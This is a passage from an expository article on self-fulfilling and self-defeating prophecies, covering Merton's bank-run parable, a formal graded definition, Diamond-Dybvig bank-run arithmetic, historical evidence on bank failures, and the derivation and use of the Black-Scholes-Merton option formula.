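# Self-fulfilling and self-defeating prophecies in economics and social life

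## What self-fulfilling and self-defeating prophecies are

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a prediction that helps bring about the event it describes, because people who learn of it act in ways that make the event more likely. A self-defeating prophecy is a prediction that leads people to act in ways that prevent the event or reduce its scale. Both make human behaviour harder to forecast, since a forecast can affect what people do once they hear it.

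Suppose the governments of two countries come to believe that war between them is inevitable. Each arms itself as a precaution and mistakes the other's arming for preparation to attack, and the growing stockpiles and suspicion eventually lead to a war that neither had planned. Now suppose an agricultural economist forecasts a wheat glut and a sharp fall in price. So many farmers believe the forecast and use their land for something else that the glut never comes, and the price may even rise. People's reactions made the belief in war come true, though it may have had no basis at first, and made the wheat forecast false, though it was sound when the economist made it.

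### Merton's definition

The example of the two countries comes from *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the essay in which the American sociologist Robert K. Merton named the phenomenon. Merton started from the sociologist W. I. Thomas's maxim that people act on what they believe about a situation, and their actions have real consequences whether or not they are right. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that makes the false belief come true. A "definition of the situation" is what the people in it believe is going on. For example, a student who is sure of failing an exam worries instead of studying, and fails. Similarly, a rumour that a sound bank is insolvent can make it insolvent.

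The word "false" matters in this definition because, once the prophecy has come true, it is hard to see that the belief was false at first. The student can point to the mark as proof that the fear was justified. Merton called the result a "reign of error", in which the prophet cites the actual course of events as evidence of having been right from the beginning.

Merton's 1948 essay mentions the self-defeating prophecy only in a footnote, under the name "suicidal prophecy". He had discussed it twelve years earlier in "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", where he argued that public predictions about society often fail because the prediction itself becomes a new element in the situation, one the forecaster did not take into account. Predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit, but Merton thought that Karl Marx's prediction had changed the process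 it described. Marx predicted that wealth would concentrate in fewer and fewer hands while the mass of workers grew poorer. Socialist agitation then made workers aware of how weak they were when bargaining alone, so they organised and bargained together, which slowed or even stopped the developments Marx had foreseen.

The mechanism is plausible, but the size of its effect is unknown, because British workers had formed trade unions before Marx published anything and nobody can observe a nineteenth century without him. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs 2011) uses Marxism to illustrate a prophecy that fulfils itself, since people who believe that capitalism must end in revolution may set about making one. One body of theory can therefore contain both self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts, so it makes little sense to classify Marxism as a whole as one or the other.

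### Earlier and later versions of the idea

Merton took the phrase "suicidal prophecies" from the Victorian logician John Venn, who had applied it to insurance tables. Venn imagined that nine in ten English people suffer from living in Madeira, while nine in ten consumptives (people with tuberculosis) benefit from it. An insurer could charge the English a high rate and consumptives a low one and break even, until English consumptives read the tables and all insured as consumptives. The English group would then lose the members who did best in Madeira, its death rate would rise, and the published table would no longer be correct. Venn admitted that his figures were fanciful, but any insurer who lets customers choose their own category faces the same problem.

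Venn makes the general argument in *Statistics as Applied to Human Action*, against John Stuart Mill's hope that a science of human nature might one day predict conduct as astronomers predict the positions of the planets. Venn replied that publishing the *Nautical Almanac* has no effect on the planets, whereas a prediction about people almost certainly has some effect on them unless the forecaster hides it or words it unintelligibly. The difficulty comes from telling people the prediction and has nothing to do with free will. It would arise even if an observer knew what people were going to do and how they would respond to an announcement. In Venn's example, the biblical prophet Jonah announces that the city of Nineveh will be destroyed. The people repent in response, and the city survives. Announcing the repentance instead would not have solved the problem, since people who expected to survive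 might never have repented. Jonah could safely have made only a conditional statement that covered both outcomes.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, applied the same idea to economic forecasting as a whole. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts his argument that any forecast published with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome, and that this would necessarily invalidate the forecast. That doesn't follow, because a forecast may bring the outcome closer to what it predicted. In 1954 three economists showed that, under a fairly mild condition, some forecast will come true even after people have reacted to it. Venn's reasoning has a similar gap, because he showed that a categorical announcement is always in danger of falsifying itself, but not that it must.

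Karl Popper, in *The Poverty of Historicism*, called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the myth in which an oracle's warning sets off the events that lead Oedipus to kill his father and marry his mother. Biggs lists the term as another name for the self-fulfilling prophecy, but Popper also used it for predictions that help prevent the predicted event. Like Merton, Popper believed for a time that the effect separates the social sciences from the natural ones. He later dropped this view because he thought expectations help to bring about what is expected in biology as well.

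The wheat forecast was already a stock example when the philosopher Roger Buck discussed it in 1963 as a "reflexive prediction". Buck's main contribution was to notice an assumption in all such examples. Adolf Grünbaum's *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"* (1963) summarises it as a tacit contrast between normal conditions and conditions that the prediction has disturbed. Saying that a forecast changed an outcome therefore implies a claim about what would have happened without the forecast.

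### An exact definition

To state the contrast, let p be the prediction, y₀ the baseline outcome (what would have happened had nobody made the prediction public), and R(p) the outcome once p is public. The response function R gives the outcome of publishing each prediction a forecaster might make. If publication has no effect, R(p) equals y₀ for every p.

A prophecy is self-fulfilling if the outcome ends up nearer to the prediction than the baseline was:

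|R(p) − p| < |y₀ − p|

It is self-defeating if the outcome ends up farther away:

|R(p) − p| > |y₀ − p|

Suppose a candidate would have won 54% of the vote without a forecast, and a forecaster predicts 60%. This baseline is six points below the prediction. If the forecast discourages the other side's supporters from voting and the candidate gets 58%, the gap shrinks to two points and the forecast is self-fulfilling. The forecast is self-defeating if the candidate's own supporters decide their votes aren't needed and the candidate gets 50%, which widens the gap to ten points.

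This sense of the terms is graded, and wider than Merton's. In his strict sense a false belief becomes true, which in this notation means that y₀ differs from p while R(p) equals p. The forecast of 60% was still wrong when the candidate got 58%, so it was self-fulfilling only in the graded sense. The graded sense is the useful one for prices, vote shares and case counts, because hardly any numerical forecast comes exactly true, whether or not it affects the outcome. The two senses coincide for yes-or-no questions, as in most of Merton's examples (the bank fails or it does not), where there are only four possibilities.

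| Would the prediction have come true unpublished? | Did it come true once published? | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Self-fulfilling prophecy |
| Yes | No | Self-defeating prophecy |
| Yes | Yes | Correct forecast |
| No | No | Mistaken forecast |

Observers can see the answer in the middle column but have to infer the one in the left-hand column. To them, a self-fulfilling prophecy therefore looks like a forecast that was simply correct, and a self-defeating prophecy looks like one that was simply wrong. Grünbaum called the first case spurious confirmation and the second spurious disconfirmation.

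If a forecast matches the baseline exactly, so that p equals y₀, publishing it can only leave the outcome unchanged or move it away from the forecast. A perfect private forecast, such as Jonah's, is therefore the most exposed to self-defeat, and a prediction must be at least somewhat wrong at the outset to fulfil itself. The outcome can also overshoot the forecast. If a forecast of 60% draws so many voters to the winning side that the candidate gets 70%, the vote has moved in the predicted direction but finished farther from the prediction than it would have without the forecast. Under the distance rule this forecast is self-defeating, though many people would hesitate to call it that. In such cases it seems best to report the direction of the movement as well as the final distance.

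### Cases that only look similar

A correct forecast is not a self-fulfilling prophecy if it doesn't affect what happens. Forecasts about comets are one example, and so are forecasts about people who ignore them or have no reason to act on them.

A prophecy is self-defeating if it makes itself false, whether the result is good or bad. A student who fails because they expected to has made a self-fulfilling prophecy with a bad outcome. Jonah's prophecy that Nineveh would be destroyed was self-defeating, and the city's people lived. People who give warnings usually hope their predictions will turn out false, so warnings that proved accurate may be ones that nobody heeded.

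Promises are harder to exclude. Someone who says "I will be there on Thursday" is more likely to turn up for having said it, so the sentence satisfies the inequality above. But the speaker is taking on an obligation, not estimating what would happen anyway, and both sides know that the words are part of the reason for the visit. Biggs makes a related point about driving on the left in Britain. Drivers keep left because they believe others will, and this shared belief sustains the practice, but they understand this and readily switch sides when they reach France.

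Some statements make themselves true without any intervening behaviour. When a medieval court declared a man an outlaw, he became one immediately. The declaration was not a prediction, and it held whatever people believed about his character. The philosopher J. L. Austin called such utterances performative. Sociologists later borrowed the word for a slower, causal effect, in which a theory or model changes what it describes once people use it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use "performativity" for any causal influence of a prediction on its target. The outlaw could still become the subject of a self-fulfilling prophecy. If his neighbours take him for a dangerous criminal and refuse him work, and he turns to robbery in order to eat, their belief has made him a robber through a process that took time and could have turned out differently.

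### Biggs's conditions

Biggs would reserve the term for a narrower class of events that meet two conditions. The belief must lead to behaviour that makes it true, and at least some of the people involved must mistakenly think the belief reflected what was already true.

One of his illustrations is a confrontation in which police believe that an unruly crowd is violent and attack it, and the crowd fights back because it was attacked. The prophecy is self-fulfilling only if the crowd actually fights back. If the police merely imagine violence in a crowd that is going home, they are showing confirmation bias. The belief must also cause the behavior, which can be tested by asking what would have happened if the police had believed something else. If they had thought the crowd harmless and held back, it would have dispersed. When people would have acted the same way whatever they believed, the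 belief is only an excuse. Biggs suspects that this is true of racial discrimination in schooling, one of Merton's own applications of the concept.

Merton requires the initial belief to be false, which is a problem in the crowd example because a crowd may be neither clearly peaceful nor clearly violent before the police deal with it. Biggs therefore refers to beliefs that are "false or arbitrary", where a belief is arbitrary if a different belief would have created a different reality. In the notation above, he compares R(p) with R(q), the outcome under a rival belief q. This comparison is useful when someone was bound to believe something and the baseline y₀ has no clear value.

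The condition about misreading is more open to dispute. The police conclude that the crowd fought because it was violent all along, a natural error because beliefs usually do follow the facts. Enemies often attack because they are aggressive, and banks often fail because they are insolvent. Misreading explains how a false belief survives its own consequences, which was what worried Merton, and requiring it excludes promises and traffic conventions. Yet Biggs concedes that the condition is ambiguous when the belief is a social theory, since people who act on a theory may partly know that they are making the world resemble it. The narrower question of whether a prediction moved an outcome does not depend on what anyone understood. The graded definition does not require misreading, so it can cover a trader who uses a pricing model knowing that other traders use it too.

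Charles Ponzi's investment scheme, in Boston in 1920, met both of Biggs's conditions for a while. Ponzi promised a return of 40% in 90 days, soon raised to 50% in 45 days, supposedly from trading international postal coupons. He never attempted the trade. He paid early investors with later investors' money, and these payments convinced more people to invest. The sums coming in quadrupled every month, and about twenty thousand people invested in July alone. The investors' misunderstanding is unusually well documented. When the authorities began to investigate, Ponzi stopped taking deposits but went on redeeming certificates. Anyone who understood the scheme would have cashed in at once, but most investors did not. The belief that the scheme paid 50% was true for those who collected in the spring and false by the end of the summer, so R(p) needs a date.

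Researchers can occasionally change a belief deliberately and observe the effects. Biggs describes an experiment by Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts, who put songs by real bands on a website where visitors could see how often others had downloaded each one. Partway through, they inverted the ranking for some visitors, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. This false belief led visitors to download the less popular songs more and the more popular songs less, but over time the very best songs gradually climbed back up the list.

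## Bank runs

Merton's main illustration of a self-fulfilling prophecy was an imaginary bank, the Last National Bank, which is flourishing in 1932 when a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. One Wednesday, two dozen men from the local steel plant and mattress factory queue at the tellers' windows to withdraw their savings. More depositors take fright and join the queue, and by the end of Thursday the withdrawals have made the bank insolvent.

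Merton insisted that the bank in his parable had been solvent and would have lasted for many years without the rumour. The bank was fictional, but he thought the parable helped to explain what had happened to hundreds of real banks in the 1930s. Economists still argue about that. It is fairly easy to show that a sound bank can fail in this way, but recent evidence suggests that few did.

A bank is solvent if its assets are worth more than it owes, and liquid if it has enough cash for the people who want their money today. Depositors can withdraw at any time, but the bank has lent most of their money to farmers, shopkeepers and house buyers who will repay it over years. It cannot call in all these loans at once, and if it sells them in a hurry it will get less than the borrowers would eventually have paid. A bank that could repay everyone eventually may therefore be unable to do so this week,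 and hurried sales to meet the first withdrawals can leave too little for the remaining depositors.

### The Diamond-Dybvig model

The standard model of bank runs comes from Diamond and Dybvig's *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983), for which they later shared a Nobel prize. Diamond's *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (2007) works through the model with simple numbers.

A hundred people each have $1 to invest. Each investment is still worth $1 if sold early, and $2 if held to the end. Twenty-five of the people will need their money early, but nobody knows at the start which twenty-five, and nobody can later check whether another person's need is real.

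A bank takes all 100, invests it, and offers each depositor a choice of 1.28 early or about 1.81 at the end. On average this pays less than investing alone (1.68 against 1.75), but it gives more to people who turn out to need their money early. Diamond measures the benefit by giving each person a utility of 1 − 1/c, where c is the amount they have to spend, so a loss lowers utility more than an equal gain raises it. The bank raises expected utility from 0.375 to 0.391.

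If only the 25 people in need withdraw, the bank sells 32 of its investments to pay them 1.28 each. The other 68 grow in value to 136, and each of the 75 patient depositors gets about 1.81. They prefer this to 1.28, so they are right to wait.

If everyone tries to withdraw early, the bank owes 128 but can raise only 100. It pays people in the order they arrive, so the money runs out after 78 of them and the other 22 get almost nothing. A patient depositor who sees this coming should join the queue, because anyone who waits will get nothing. The bank is vulnerable because it promised more than 1 to people who withdraw early. If it had promised exactly 1, it could have paid all 100 depositors at once, but they would have had no protection against bad luck.

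Between these extremes, if n people withdraw early, each person who waits receives 2(100 − 1.28n)/(100 − n).

| People who withdraw early | Investments the bank must sell | Payment to each person who waits |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32.0 | 1.81 |
| 40 | 51.2 | 1.63 |
| 50 | 64.0 | 1.44 |
| 56 | 71.7 | 1.29 |
| 57 | 73.0 | 1.26 |
| 70 | 89.6 | 0.69 |
| 78 | 99.8 | 0.01 |

A patient depositor gets more by waiting as long as the last column is above 1.28, which is the case when n is below 56.25. They should therefore wait unless they expect at least 57 withdrawals.

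In the notation used earlier, p is the number of withdrawals everyone expects and R(p) is the number that follow. If p is 56 or less, only the 25 people in need withdraw. If it is 57 or more, all 100 depositors do. Two predictions, 25 and 100, therefore come true when everyone believes them. Economists call a prediction with this property, R(p) = p, a fixed point. A forecast of 60 is not a fixed point, because all 100 depositors would withdraw if everyone believed it. That outcome is 40 above the forecast, while the baseline of 25 is only 35 below it.

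Merton's depositors believe something false about the bank's assets, but depositors in the Diamond-Dybvig model need not. They may all know that the bank's investments are good and still run because each expects the others to. Diamond gives the example of a newspaper story that a bank is doing badly. The story could start a run even if many readers know it is wrong, since they may expect other people to act on it. Depositors who run for this reason understand the situation correctly, so their run is self-fulfilling in the graded sense but not in Biggs's.

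A little nervousness is not enough to start a run. Someone who expects 27 withdrawals instead of 25 will still wait, and waiting becomes a mistake only if the expected number more than doubles. The trigger therefore has to be something that nearly everyone sees and believes that others have seen. Diamond suggests this gave banks a good reason to have a large lobby, because passers-by might mistake a queue on the pavement for a run.

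The model does not predict which of the two outcomes will occur, but it does have a testable implication. If runs were pure panics of this kind, they would strike sound and unsound banks more or less at random.

### Promises that prevent runs

The bank in the model could protect itself by announcing in advance that it will pay only the first 25 people who ask. However long the queue, the bank would keep 68 invested and everyone who waited would get 1.81. Patient depositors would have no reason to run, so the bank would never have to turn anyone away. Real banks often suspended withdrawals like this, but they couldn't know how many customers would need cash. If 35 people need their money and the bank pays only 25, ten of them go without.

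Deposit insurance avoids this difficulty. The government promises that depositors will get their 1.28 or 1.81 whatever anyone else does. If they believe it, they needn't worry about the queue, and only the 25 in need withdraw. R(p) is then 25 for every p, so calm is the only fixed point. The bank's assets could not cover the promise in a full run, so the government would have to raise the rest through taxes. Diamond thinks the power to tax gives the government an advantage over private insurers, who might fail in the same panic or have to hold large reserves. As long as depositors trust the guarantee, the government seldom has to pay, so their trust helps make the guarantee true, although it is a promise rather than a prediction.

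Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, made a comparable promise in July 2012, saying the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Investors who feared that the currency union might break up were demanding high interest rates from countries such as Spain and Italy. Those rates made the countries' debts harder to repay, which gave investors more reason to fear a breakup. That September the bank announced a programme to buy the bonds of governments that accepted certain conditions. Interest rates fell, and the bank never bought any bonds under the programme.

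Draghi's pledge was a looser commitment than deposit insurance. A deposit insurance law binds the government in advance, which Diamond counts as an advantage over policies that leave officials free to decide during the crisis. Draghi's programme left the central bank much discretion, and nobody found out how much it would have bought. It is also unclear how much of the fear was baseless. Some of these governments had serious debt problems, and a credible buyer of last resort would have lowered their interest rates whether investors had been panicking or judging the risk correctly.

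Merton pointed to deposit insurance as proof that institutions can stop a self-fulfilling prophecy. By his figures, an average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations during the 1920s, and 2,276 a year around the crash of 1929. In the twelve years after the creation of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) in 1933, the average was 28. Deposit insurance may not explain the whole fall, because other banking laws took effect at the same time and thousands of the weakest banks had already closed.

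Insurance also changes what happens to a bank that really is insolvent. *Bank Failures*, a review by Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), reports that the average failing bank lost 14% of its deposits just before it failed in the years before federal insurance, and has lost only about 2% since. Supervisors now usually close failing banks, often after a delay, and some failing banks even attract new insured deposits. A low number of failures can therefore reflect insolvent banks staying open as well as depositors no longer panicking about sound ones. In states that had tried deposit insurance before the federal scheme, insured banks expanded their lending and cut their safety margins during the farm boom of the First World War, then suffered heavy losses when crop prices fell.

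### Silicon Valley Bank

In 2023, American deposit insurance covered up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology start-ups, held most of its deposits in accounts above that limit. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed to raise capital. The next day its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and regulators closed it on the morning of 10 March.

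The speed of the run fits the Diamond-Dybvig model well. The customers were mostly businesses with deposits far above the insurance limit, they heard the same news at the same time, and they could move their money without standing in a queue. But unlike the Last National Bank, this bank was already in trouble. Correia and colleagues note in their review that the banks that failed that month had suffered large losses on long-term securities, which were pushing them towards insolvency. A bond whose price has fallen still pays in full if held to maturity, so patient depositors might have seen the bank through. However, they would have had to leave their money there at low interest for years when they could earn more elsewhere.

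Other banks had runs that month too. The review cites a study by Marco Cipriani, Thomas Eisenbach and Anna Kovner that identified runs on 22 banks. Weak banks were more likely to have a run, but so were banks with publicly traded shares. The second finding fits the idea that runs need a signal everyone can see, such as a falling share price.

News reports may have played a similar part. According to ABA Banking Journal's *New York Fed study examines media role in 2023 bank failures* (2025), researchers found that coverage affected how risky investors thought the banks were at least as much as the banks' underlying condition did. This is evidence about investors' beliefs, but showing that the coverage was self-fulfilling would also require knowing which banks would have survived without it.

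### How often panic ruins a sound bank

The best-known candidate for a real-life example of Merton's parable is the Bank of United States in New York, which failed in December 1930 in what was then the largest bank failure in history. Milton Friedman called it a "perfectly good bank" that a run had destroyed, and he and Anna Schwartz treated its collapse as a turning point in the Great Depression. Later historians judged the bank more harshly. It had grown very fast in the 1920s and lent heavily on property as the market fell. It had also lent to its own insiders and used fraud to conceal its weakness. Bank examiners knew about these problems well before the run.

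*Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) examines whether a bank's failure could be predicted from its published accounts. It uses the balance sheets of about 37,000 American banks between 1863 and 2024, of which 5,120 failed. For the period before deposit insurance, the data cover only national banks, which had a federal charter.

There were usually warning signs before a bank failed. Failing banks had typically been losing money for several years and relying more and more on expensive borrowing. A bank in the worst 5% for both solvency and reliance on such borrowing had more than a 25% chance of failing within three years. A simple statistical model could also help predict failures a year ahead. Given one bank that was about to fail and one that wasn't, it would rate the failing bank as riskier 86% of the time before deposit insurance, and at least 90% of the time in the modern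 period. Failures that involved runs were about as predictable as the rest.

This counts heavily against the idea that runs bring down healthy banks at random. Panic may still play a part, because depositors might panic only when a bank is already weak. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 90 and has 20 in cash, so its loans must eventually bring in at least 70. If the bank fails, its loans lose a fifth of their value, because whoever takes them over knows the borrowers less well. If the loans are worth less than 70 to the bank, it is insolvent whatever the depositors do. If they are worth more than 87.5, they would cover the remaining deposits even after a failure, so depositors have no need to run. Between 70 and 87.5, the bank will survive if depositors stay and fail if they leave.

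Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner developed a version of the Diamond-Dybvig model in which depositors each have slightly different information about the bank. Depositors run when the bank's condition falls below a threshold, which lies within the range where the bank fails only if they run. Runs in that range are self-fulfilling, but they happen only to weak banks, so an economist could have predicted them from the accounts.

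Correia and colleagues estimated how many failed banks were in the middle range by looking at what their assets fetched afterwards. Before federal insurance, recoveries averaged 75% of what a failed bank owed, and 72% after a large outflow of deposits. In the example above, 72% of the remaining 70 is about 50. Even if failure had destroyed a fifth of the loans' value, they would have been worth only about 63 to the bank beforehand, less than the 70 it needed. A typical bank that failed after a run was therefore probably already insolvent.

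The calculation depends on how much value a failure destroys, which nobody can observe directly. Runs on solvent banks account for about 8% of failures before federal insurance if failure destroys no value, and 22% if it destroys 20%. The authors regard both assumptions as extreme, though a 20% loss doesn't seem unreasonable for loans that depend on a banker's knowledge of local borrowers. Even at the higher estimate, most failures would have had some other cause. Government examiners blamed runs or a shortage of cash for fewer than 20 of more than 2,000 failures, but their records are incomplete for the 1930s, when panic was most likely to have mattered.

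The failures were also easy to predict, which is odd because alert depositors should leave as soon as a bank's published accounts show trouble, causing it to fail before the warning signs build up. Many depositors evidently stayed for years. In these records, those who failed to notice a bad bank's decline may well outnumber those who ran from a sound bank by several to one.

### False rumours about real banks

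*Failing Banks* covers only banks that failed, so it leaves out sound banks that survived a run. Those cases are essential for testing Merton's parable, because in them a prophecy of ruin did not come true. In *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) looked for such cases by using large language models to search 372 million historical newspaper articles. They identified 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934.

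More than half of these banks survived. Strong banks suffered runs, especially after bad news about the economy or about other banks in the same city, but they rarely failed as a result. Among national banks in the weakest tenth by financial condition, 59% of runs ended in failure.

The closest thing to a direct test of the parable is a group of 53 runs on national banks that newspapers attributed to misinformation or confusion, unrelated to the bank's condition or the economy. About six of these runs (11%) ended in failure, compared with around 40% of other runs. Correia and colleagues found that the banks that failed after these 53 runs had been hiding losses.

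These numbers probably understate slightly how often false rumours destroyed sound banks. Reporters had much more reason to call a rumour false if the bank was still open a week later than if it had closed. Some sound banks that a rumour destroyed may therefore be missing from the 53, because their failure made the rumour look justified. Merton's "reign of error" could thus have affected the newspapers on which the test depends. Hidden losses are also easier to find in a failed bank, because someone examines its books. Still, many cases would have to be misclassified to raise 11% to the near-certain failure in the parable.

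Sound banks survived because they had options that Millingville never tried, all of which work better when a bank is sound. Some paid everyone who asked and had truckloads of cash delivered to the front door for depositors to see. Owners put in more money, or other banks lent it. In many cities the local clearing house, an association of banks that settled payments among its members, inspected the troubled bank and lent to it if it was sound. More than a quarter of the banks that survived a run closed temporarily and reopened, often after an examination had reassured their depositors.

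Whether a bank survives a run also depends on who starts it. The Emigrant Industrial Savings Bank in New York withstood an unwarranted run by poorly informed depositors in 1854, but had to suspend payments in 1857, when better-informed customers began the withdrawals. More recently, long-standing relationships with depositors helped an Indian bank survive a false rumour. A rumour is less likely to fulfil itself if some of the people who hear it know enough about the bank to doubt it and leave their money there.

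### What remains of the panic view

The case for panic as a cause of bank failures is strongest in the Great Depression. At its height, more banks failed than would have been expected from their earlier accounts, and shortages of cash seem to have played a larger part than at other times. Gary Richardson and William Troost compared banks under two regional branches of the Federal Reserve, one in Atlanta, which lent generously to banks in trouble, and one in St. Louis, which did not. Significantly fewer banks suspended business in the Atlanta district, particularly during the panic of 1930. Emergency loans can also keep an insolvent bank open, so this doesn't prove that all the rescued banks were sound. But lending also held up better in the Atlanta district and the economy recovered sooner, which suggests that the loans did more than delay failures that would have happened anyway.

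An essay from the Cato Institute criticises the Diamond-Dybvig model for resting on myths about American banking, and cites Barrie Wigmore's argument that the run of 1933 was a run on the dollar rather than on the banks. On this account, people expected Franklin Roosevelt to devalue the currency when he became president, and wanted gold before he did. They could sensibly withdraw their money even from banks they thought sound, so their withdrawals would not be evidence of a false belief about banks.

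Depositors sometimes withdraw their money because they worry about what other depositors will do. A study of individual account records from around the Greek debt crisis of 2014 and 2015 attributed a third of withdrawals to this worry and the other two thirds to the worsening condition of the economy and the banks.

A run can also damage a bank without causing it to fail. In the newspaper data, deposits and loans at banks that survived a run each fell by about 7% of the bank's earlier assets, and the effect lasted more than four years. Nearly all of this effect came from banks that were weak before the run. At strong banks, the fall was small and hard to distinguish statistically from zero.

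## The Black-Scholes-Merton option formula and how traders came to use it

An option is a contract that lets its holder buy or sell something, such as a share, at an agreed price. In *The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities* (1973), the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes gave a formula for what an option should cost. Within a few years, traders at a new exchange in Chicago were using it to choose which options to buy and sell.

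The Black-Scholes-Merton formula predicts the price an option would have if nobody could make a riskless profit by trading it, whereas depositors in a bank run act on a forecast of what other depositors will do. Anyone who trusts the formula has a reason to sell options that cost more than this price and buy options that cost less, and these trades tend to push market prices towards it.

### What an option is worth

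A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy an asset at a set price (the strike price) on or before the date the option expires. A put option gives the right to sell. Suppose someone holds a call on a share with a strike price of 100. If the share trades at 130 on the last day, the holder can buy it for 100 and immediately sell it for 130, so the call is worth 30. If the share trades at 90, the call is worth nothing, because nobody would pay 100 for the share. At expiry, then, a call is worth the share price minus the strike price, or zero if that is negative.

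The value before expiry is much less obvious. With a year to go and the share at 100, the call must be worth something, since the share may rise and the holder can't lose more than the call cost. It can't be worth more than the share, but that leaves a wide range. The natural method is to average the call's possible payoffs, weighting each by its probability, and then reduce the result to allow for the wait and the risk. This requires knowing how fast investors expect the share to grow and how much extra return they demand for holding something as risky as a call, and nobody can observe either number.

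In *An Equation and its Worlds*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2003) describes how earlier theorists struggled with these unknowns. The French mathematician Louis Bachelier modelled bond prices as a random walk in his 1900 thesis and used the model to study options. His model allowed prices to fall below zero, so economists in the 1950s replaced it with a log-normal one, in which the logarithm of the price follows a bell curve and the price stays positive. Case Sprenkle then derived a formula for warrants, which are call options that a company issues on its own shares. He hoped to infer investors' expectations and attitude to risk from warrant prices, but found the estimates impossible to obtain. Formulas by Paul Samuelson and James Boness also depended on expected returns that nobody could measure directly.

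Edward Thorp, a mathematician who had beaten casinos at blackjack by counting cards, came closest to the formula before Black and Scholes. He and the economist Sheen Kassouf looked for overpriced warrants, sold them, and bought some of the company's shares to offset the risk. If a warrant gained about $1 whenever the share gained $3, one share would offset three warrants. Thorp needed a figure for the share's expected growth, so he used the riskless interest rate (the rate on a loan that is certain to be repaid). By 1967 this gave him almost the same formula that Black and Scholes would publish, but he told MacKenzie that it was "guesswork not proof".

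### Copying an option with shares and a loan

The proof depends on working out what it would cost to copy the option. Suppose a share costs 100 today and will be worth either 120 or 90 at expiry. A call with a strike price of 100 will then pay either 20 or 0. For simplicity, assume the interest rate is zero.

Someone who buys two thirds of a share and borrows 60 to help pay for it will end up with exactly the same amounts:

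| Share price at expiry | Two thirds of a share | Loan to repay | What is left | What the call pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 90 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Two thirds of a share costs 66.67 today, and the loan covers 60 of that, so this replicating portfolio costs 6.67. The call must cost 6.67 too. If it cost 8, a trader could sell the call, build the portfolio for 6.67 and keep 1.33. The portfolio would cover whatever the trader later owed on the call. If the call cost 5, the trader could borrow two thirds of a share and sell it for 66.67, which is called short selling. After buying the call for 5 and setting aside 60, the trader would keep 1.67. The 60 and the payoff from the call would together cover buying back the two thirds of a share at either price.

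The calculation never used the probability that the share would rise. An optimist who thinks the chance is 90% expects the call to pay 18 on average, while a pessimist who puts it at 10% expects only 2. They can still agree that the call should cost 6.67, because both can copy it for that amount. They disagree about whether the share is a bargain at 100.

A shortcut gives the same answer. If the share's expected growth were zero, like the interest rate, the chance of a rise would be one third, since a third of 120 plus two thirds of 90 is 100. The call's average payoff would then be a third of 20, or 6.67. The shortcut works even if the true chance isn't one third, because the price doesn't depend on the true chance. It also explains why Thorp's guess was right.

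Real shares can take many prices, so the copier has to adjust the portfolio as the price moves. Suppose a share at 100 moves up or down by 10, and then by 10 again, so that it ends at 120, 100 or 80. The copier puts in 5 and borrows 45 to buy half a share. If the share falls to 90, the half share is worth 45, which repays the loan exactly, and the call can no longer pay anything. If the share rises to 110, the copier borrows another 55 and buys the other half. After the second move, the share is worth 20 or 0 more than the debt of 100, which matches what the call pays. The copier adds no money after the first 5, so the call is worth 5.

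This method requires buying more shares after the price has risen and selling them after it has fallen. Portfolio insurance, which was popular before the 1987 crash, used the same kind of trading to protect large holdings of shares.

### The formula

Black and Scholes assumed that a trader could adjust the portfolio continuously. They started from the opposite position, in which someone owns shares and has sold calls against them. Suppose a share costs $15, a call on it costs $5, and the call gains 50 cents for each dollar the share gains. A trader who buys one share and sells two calls has a stake of $5. In Black and Scholes's illustration, if the share jumps to $20 or drops to $10 before the trader can adjust, the stake shrinks to $4.25 either way, because the loss depends on the size of the move rather than its direction.

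The trader also gains as time passes, because a call normally loses value as its expiry approaches. If the share price moves continuously at a constant volatility, constant adjustment makes the losses from its movements predictable, so the overall return becomes certain. An investment with a certain return must earn the riskless rate, or traders could borrow money and profit from the difference. Written as an equation, this condition is

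∂C/∂t + ½σ²S² ∂²C/∂S² + rS ∂C/∂S = rC

where C is the value of the call, S the share price, t the date, r the riskless interest rate and σ the share's volatility. The first term is the effect of time passing, and the second is the effect of the share's fluctuations. The terms with r in them are interest on the shares and on the call. As MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, notes, physicists already knew a version of this equation, which describes how heat spreads.

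Only one solution also gives the correct value at expiry:

C = S N(d₁) − K e^(−rT) N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

Here K is the strike price and T is the number of years until expiry. N(d) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve is below d, ln is the natural logarithm, and e is about 2.718. The factor e^(−rT) converts a payment at expiry into its value today.

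The formula's two terms correspond to the two parts of the replicating portfolio. N(d₁) is the number of shares to hold for each call, and everything after the minus sign is the amount to borrow. If the share price and strike price are both 100, the call expires in a year, the interest rate is 5% and volatility is 20%, d₁ is 0.35 and d₂ is 0.15. A trader replicating the call holds 0.637 of a share, worth 63.68, and borrows 53.23, so the call costs about 10.45.

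Raising the volatility to 30% increases the price to 14.23, and lowering it to 10% reduces the price to 6.80. Volatility makes a call more valuable because its holder gains from large rises in the share price but can lose no more than the call's purchase price from large falls. A trader can look up the other four inputs, but has to estimate how volatile the share will be until expiry. The formula doesn't include the share's expected growth, which Sprenkle had been unable to estimate.

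### Two arguments for the same equation

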